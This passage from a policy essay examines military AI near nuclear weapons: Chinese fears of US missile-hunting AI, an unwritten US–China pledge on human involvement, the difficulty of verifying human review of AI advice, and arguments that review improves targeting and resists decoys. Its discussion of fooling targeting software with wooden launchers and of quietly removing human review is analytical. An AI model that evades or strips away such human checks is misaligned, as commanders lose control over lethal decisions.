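Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, because leaders may have only minutes to decide and can't undo a mistake. In November 2026 the New York Times published a review of more than 100 Chinese studies. Its main finding is the title of Stanciuc (2026), *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could cut the time the US takes to decide on nuclear use from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

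This is a scenario, and La Nouvelle Tribune stresses that the review doesn't show that AI can already find China's missiles, especially the mobile or hidden ones. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the New York Times that nobody was handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI would now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

The 90 seconds may also matter less than they seem to, because a state planning a first strike chooses when to begin and can spend weeks deciding. Only the hunt for mobile launchers has to be fast. China therefore has most reason to fear better American surveillance, which would threaten its missiles even if the president took a month to decide.

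China could respond by preparing to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, but this would leave its leaders less time to recognize a false alarm. Two Chinese military institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*.

China could instead make its weapons harder to destroy. It has built about 320 new silos in its northern deserts, and in July it tested a long-range missile launched from a submarine. Whatever first prompted these projects, the money spent on them gives a leader more time to think, because more missiles would survive a first strike. The drawback for other countries is that a China that feels vulnerable may be less willing to limit its arsenal, which has about 620 warheads, compared with 3,700 in the American stockpile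 and 4,400 in the Russian one.

### Whether rivals could check each other's promises

A state would feel less pressure to drop review if it knew its rivals were keeping theirs. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said the two had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* adds that Bessent didn't define a major operation or say how compliance could be checked. If a strike on one radar doesn't count as major, a government could let AI launch a thousand such strikes without human involvement and still keep the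 promise.

The two countries don't even share a vocabulary for AI. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) describes unofficial US–China talks whose participants had tried to agree on a glossary of AI terms but hadn't finished it. The Chinese participants had begun to define "meaningful human control," a term the Americans didn't use.

Even with clear definitions, inspection would remain a problem. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked alike from outside although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the missiles' warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for software. Operators could change a system's settings the day after an inspector saw it wait for an officer's approval. Inspectors who saw the software might also learn how to deceive it.

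Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power used for military AI, if research confirms that more computing power means more risk. Monitoring might one day limit how capable an adviser becomes, but it wouldn't show whether anyone reviews the advice, because removing the review takes no extra computing power. The treaty against biological weapons is a discouraging precedent. Decades of negotiation have failed to produce a formal inspection system, partly because so much biological research, like AI research, is in private hands and has peaceful uses.

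苏 and 贾 (2025), two scholars in Shanghai, argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* that the nuclear comparison misleads people because it hides differences between the technologies. They also argue that treating AI as a second Cold War leaves out every country except China and the United States. A bargain between those two wouldn't bind anyone else who could build or buy a fast targeting system.

As a more modest step, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) proposes that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. They could start with something narrow, such as software that recommends a launch based on a single sensor.

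Some limits would probably last without inspection because governments want them anyway. No president gains, for example, from software that can start a nuclear war he hasn't chosen. A promise to review every strike on a mobile launcher is much less likely to last, because breaking it brings a real advantage and the other side might never find out.

### Whether control makes an adviser more useful

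The opposite view is that control adds to military capability, because officers will use software they can trust and correct. The Scarlet Dragon exercises support the part about correction, since the corps got a better tool because its soldiers helped fix the image recognition.

The argument about trust is less convincing. Horowitz and Kahn found that describing an algorithm as thoroughly tested made people only slightly more likely to follow it. The number of Maven users doubled during 2026, although the Pentagon had published little about how often the system was wrong. Officers apparently adopt useful software whether or not it comes with strong controls.

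Control does more to improve the results. Suppose an army has 100 missiles and software that is correct for 90 percent of the targets it proposes. If the army fires at everything the software proposes, 90 missiles go to real targets. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, about 98 do. Even if the reviewers also reject 5 percent of the sound proposals, the army needs only about 114 proposals to use all its missiles, which the software can easily produce. Review makes the army more effective because it has fewer missiles than proposed targets. With very cheap weapons, the military gain would mostly disappear, though people living near the wrong targets would still benefit.

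Review also makes deception harder. An enemy who learns that software fires at anything shaped like a launcher can set out ten wooden launchers and use up ten missiles. A reviewer might notice that none of the decoys has left tyre tracks. The enemy can improve them, but that takes time and money.

Many controls don't slow a strike at all, as the table shows.

| Control | Main cost | Time added to each strike |
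|---|---|---|
| Review of every recommendation | Officers, and speed when a target may move | Up to an hour in the example |
| A second person's approval | Speed | Minutes or longer |
| Source links and logs | Money | Almost none |
| Tests before an upgrade | Later access to the new version | None |
| A copy on the state's own network | Money | None |
| A second supplier | Money and repeated tests | None |
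| A right to inspect training data | Fewer willing suppliers | None |
| Planning drills by hand | Officers' working hours | None |

Hegseth's memo puts "cycle time" and "adoption rates" side by side, but cycle time is how long a headquarters takes to act, while the adoption rate is how quickly new software reaches it. He has also said that the Department of War now treats barriers in testing and in permission to operate as "operational risks." Removing these barriers would speed up adoption, but it would make an individual strike faster only if the new software was faster.
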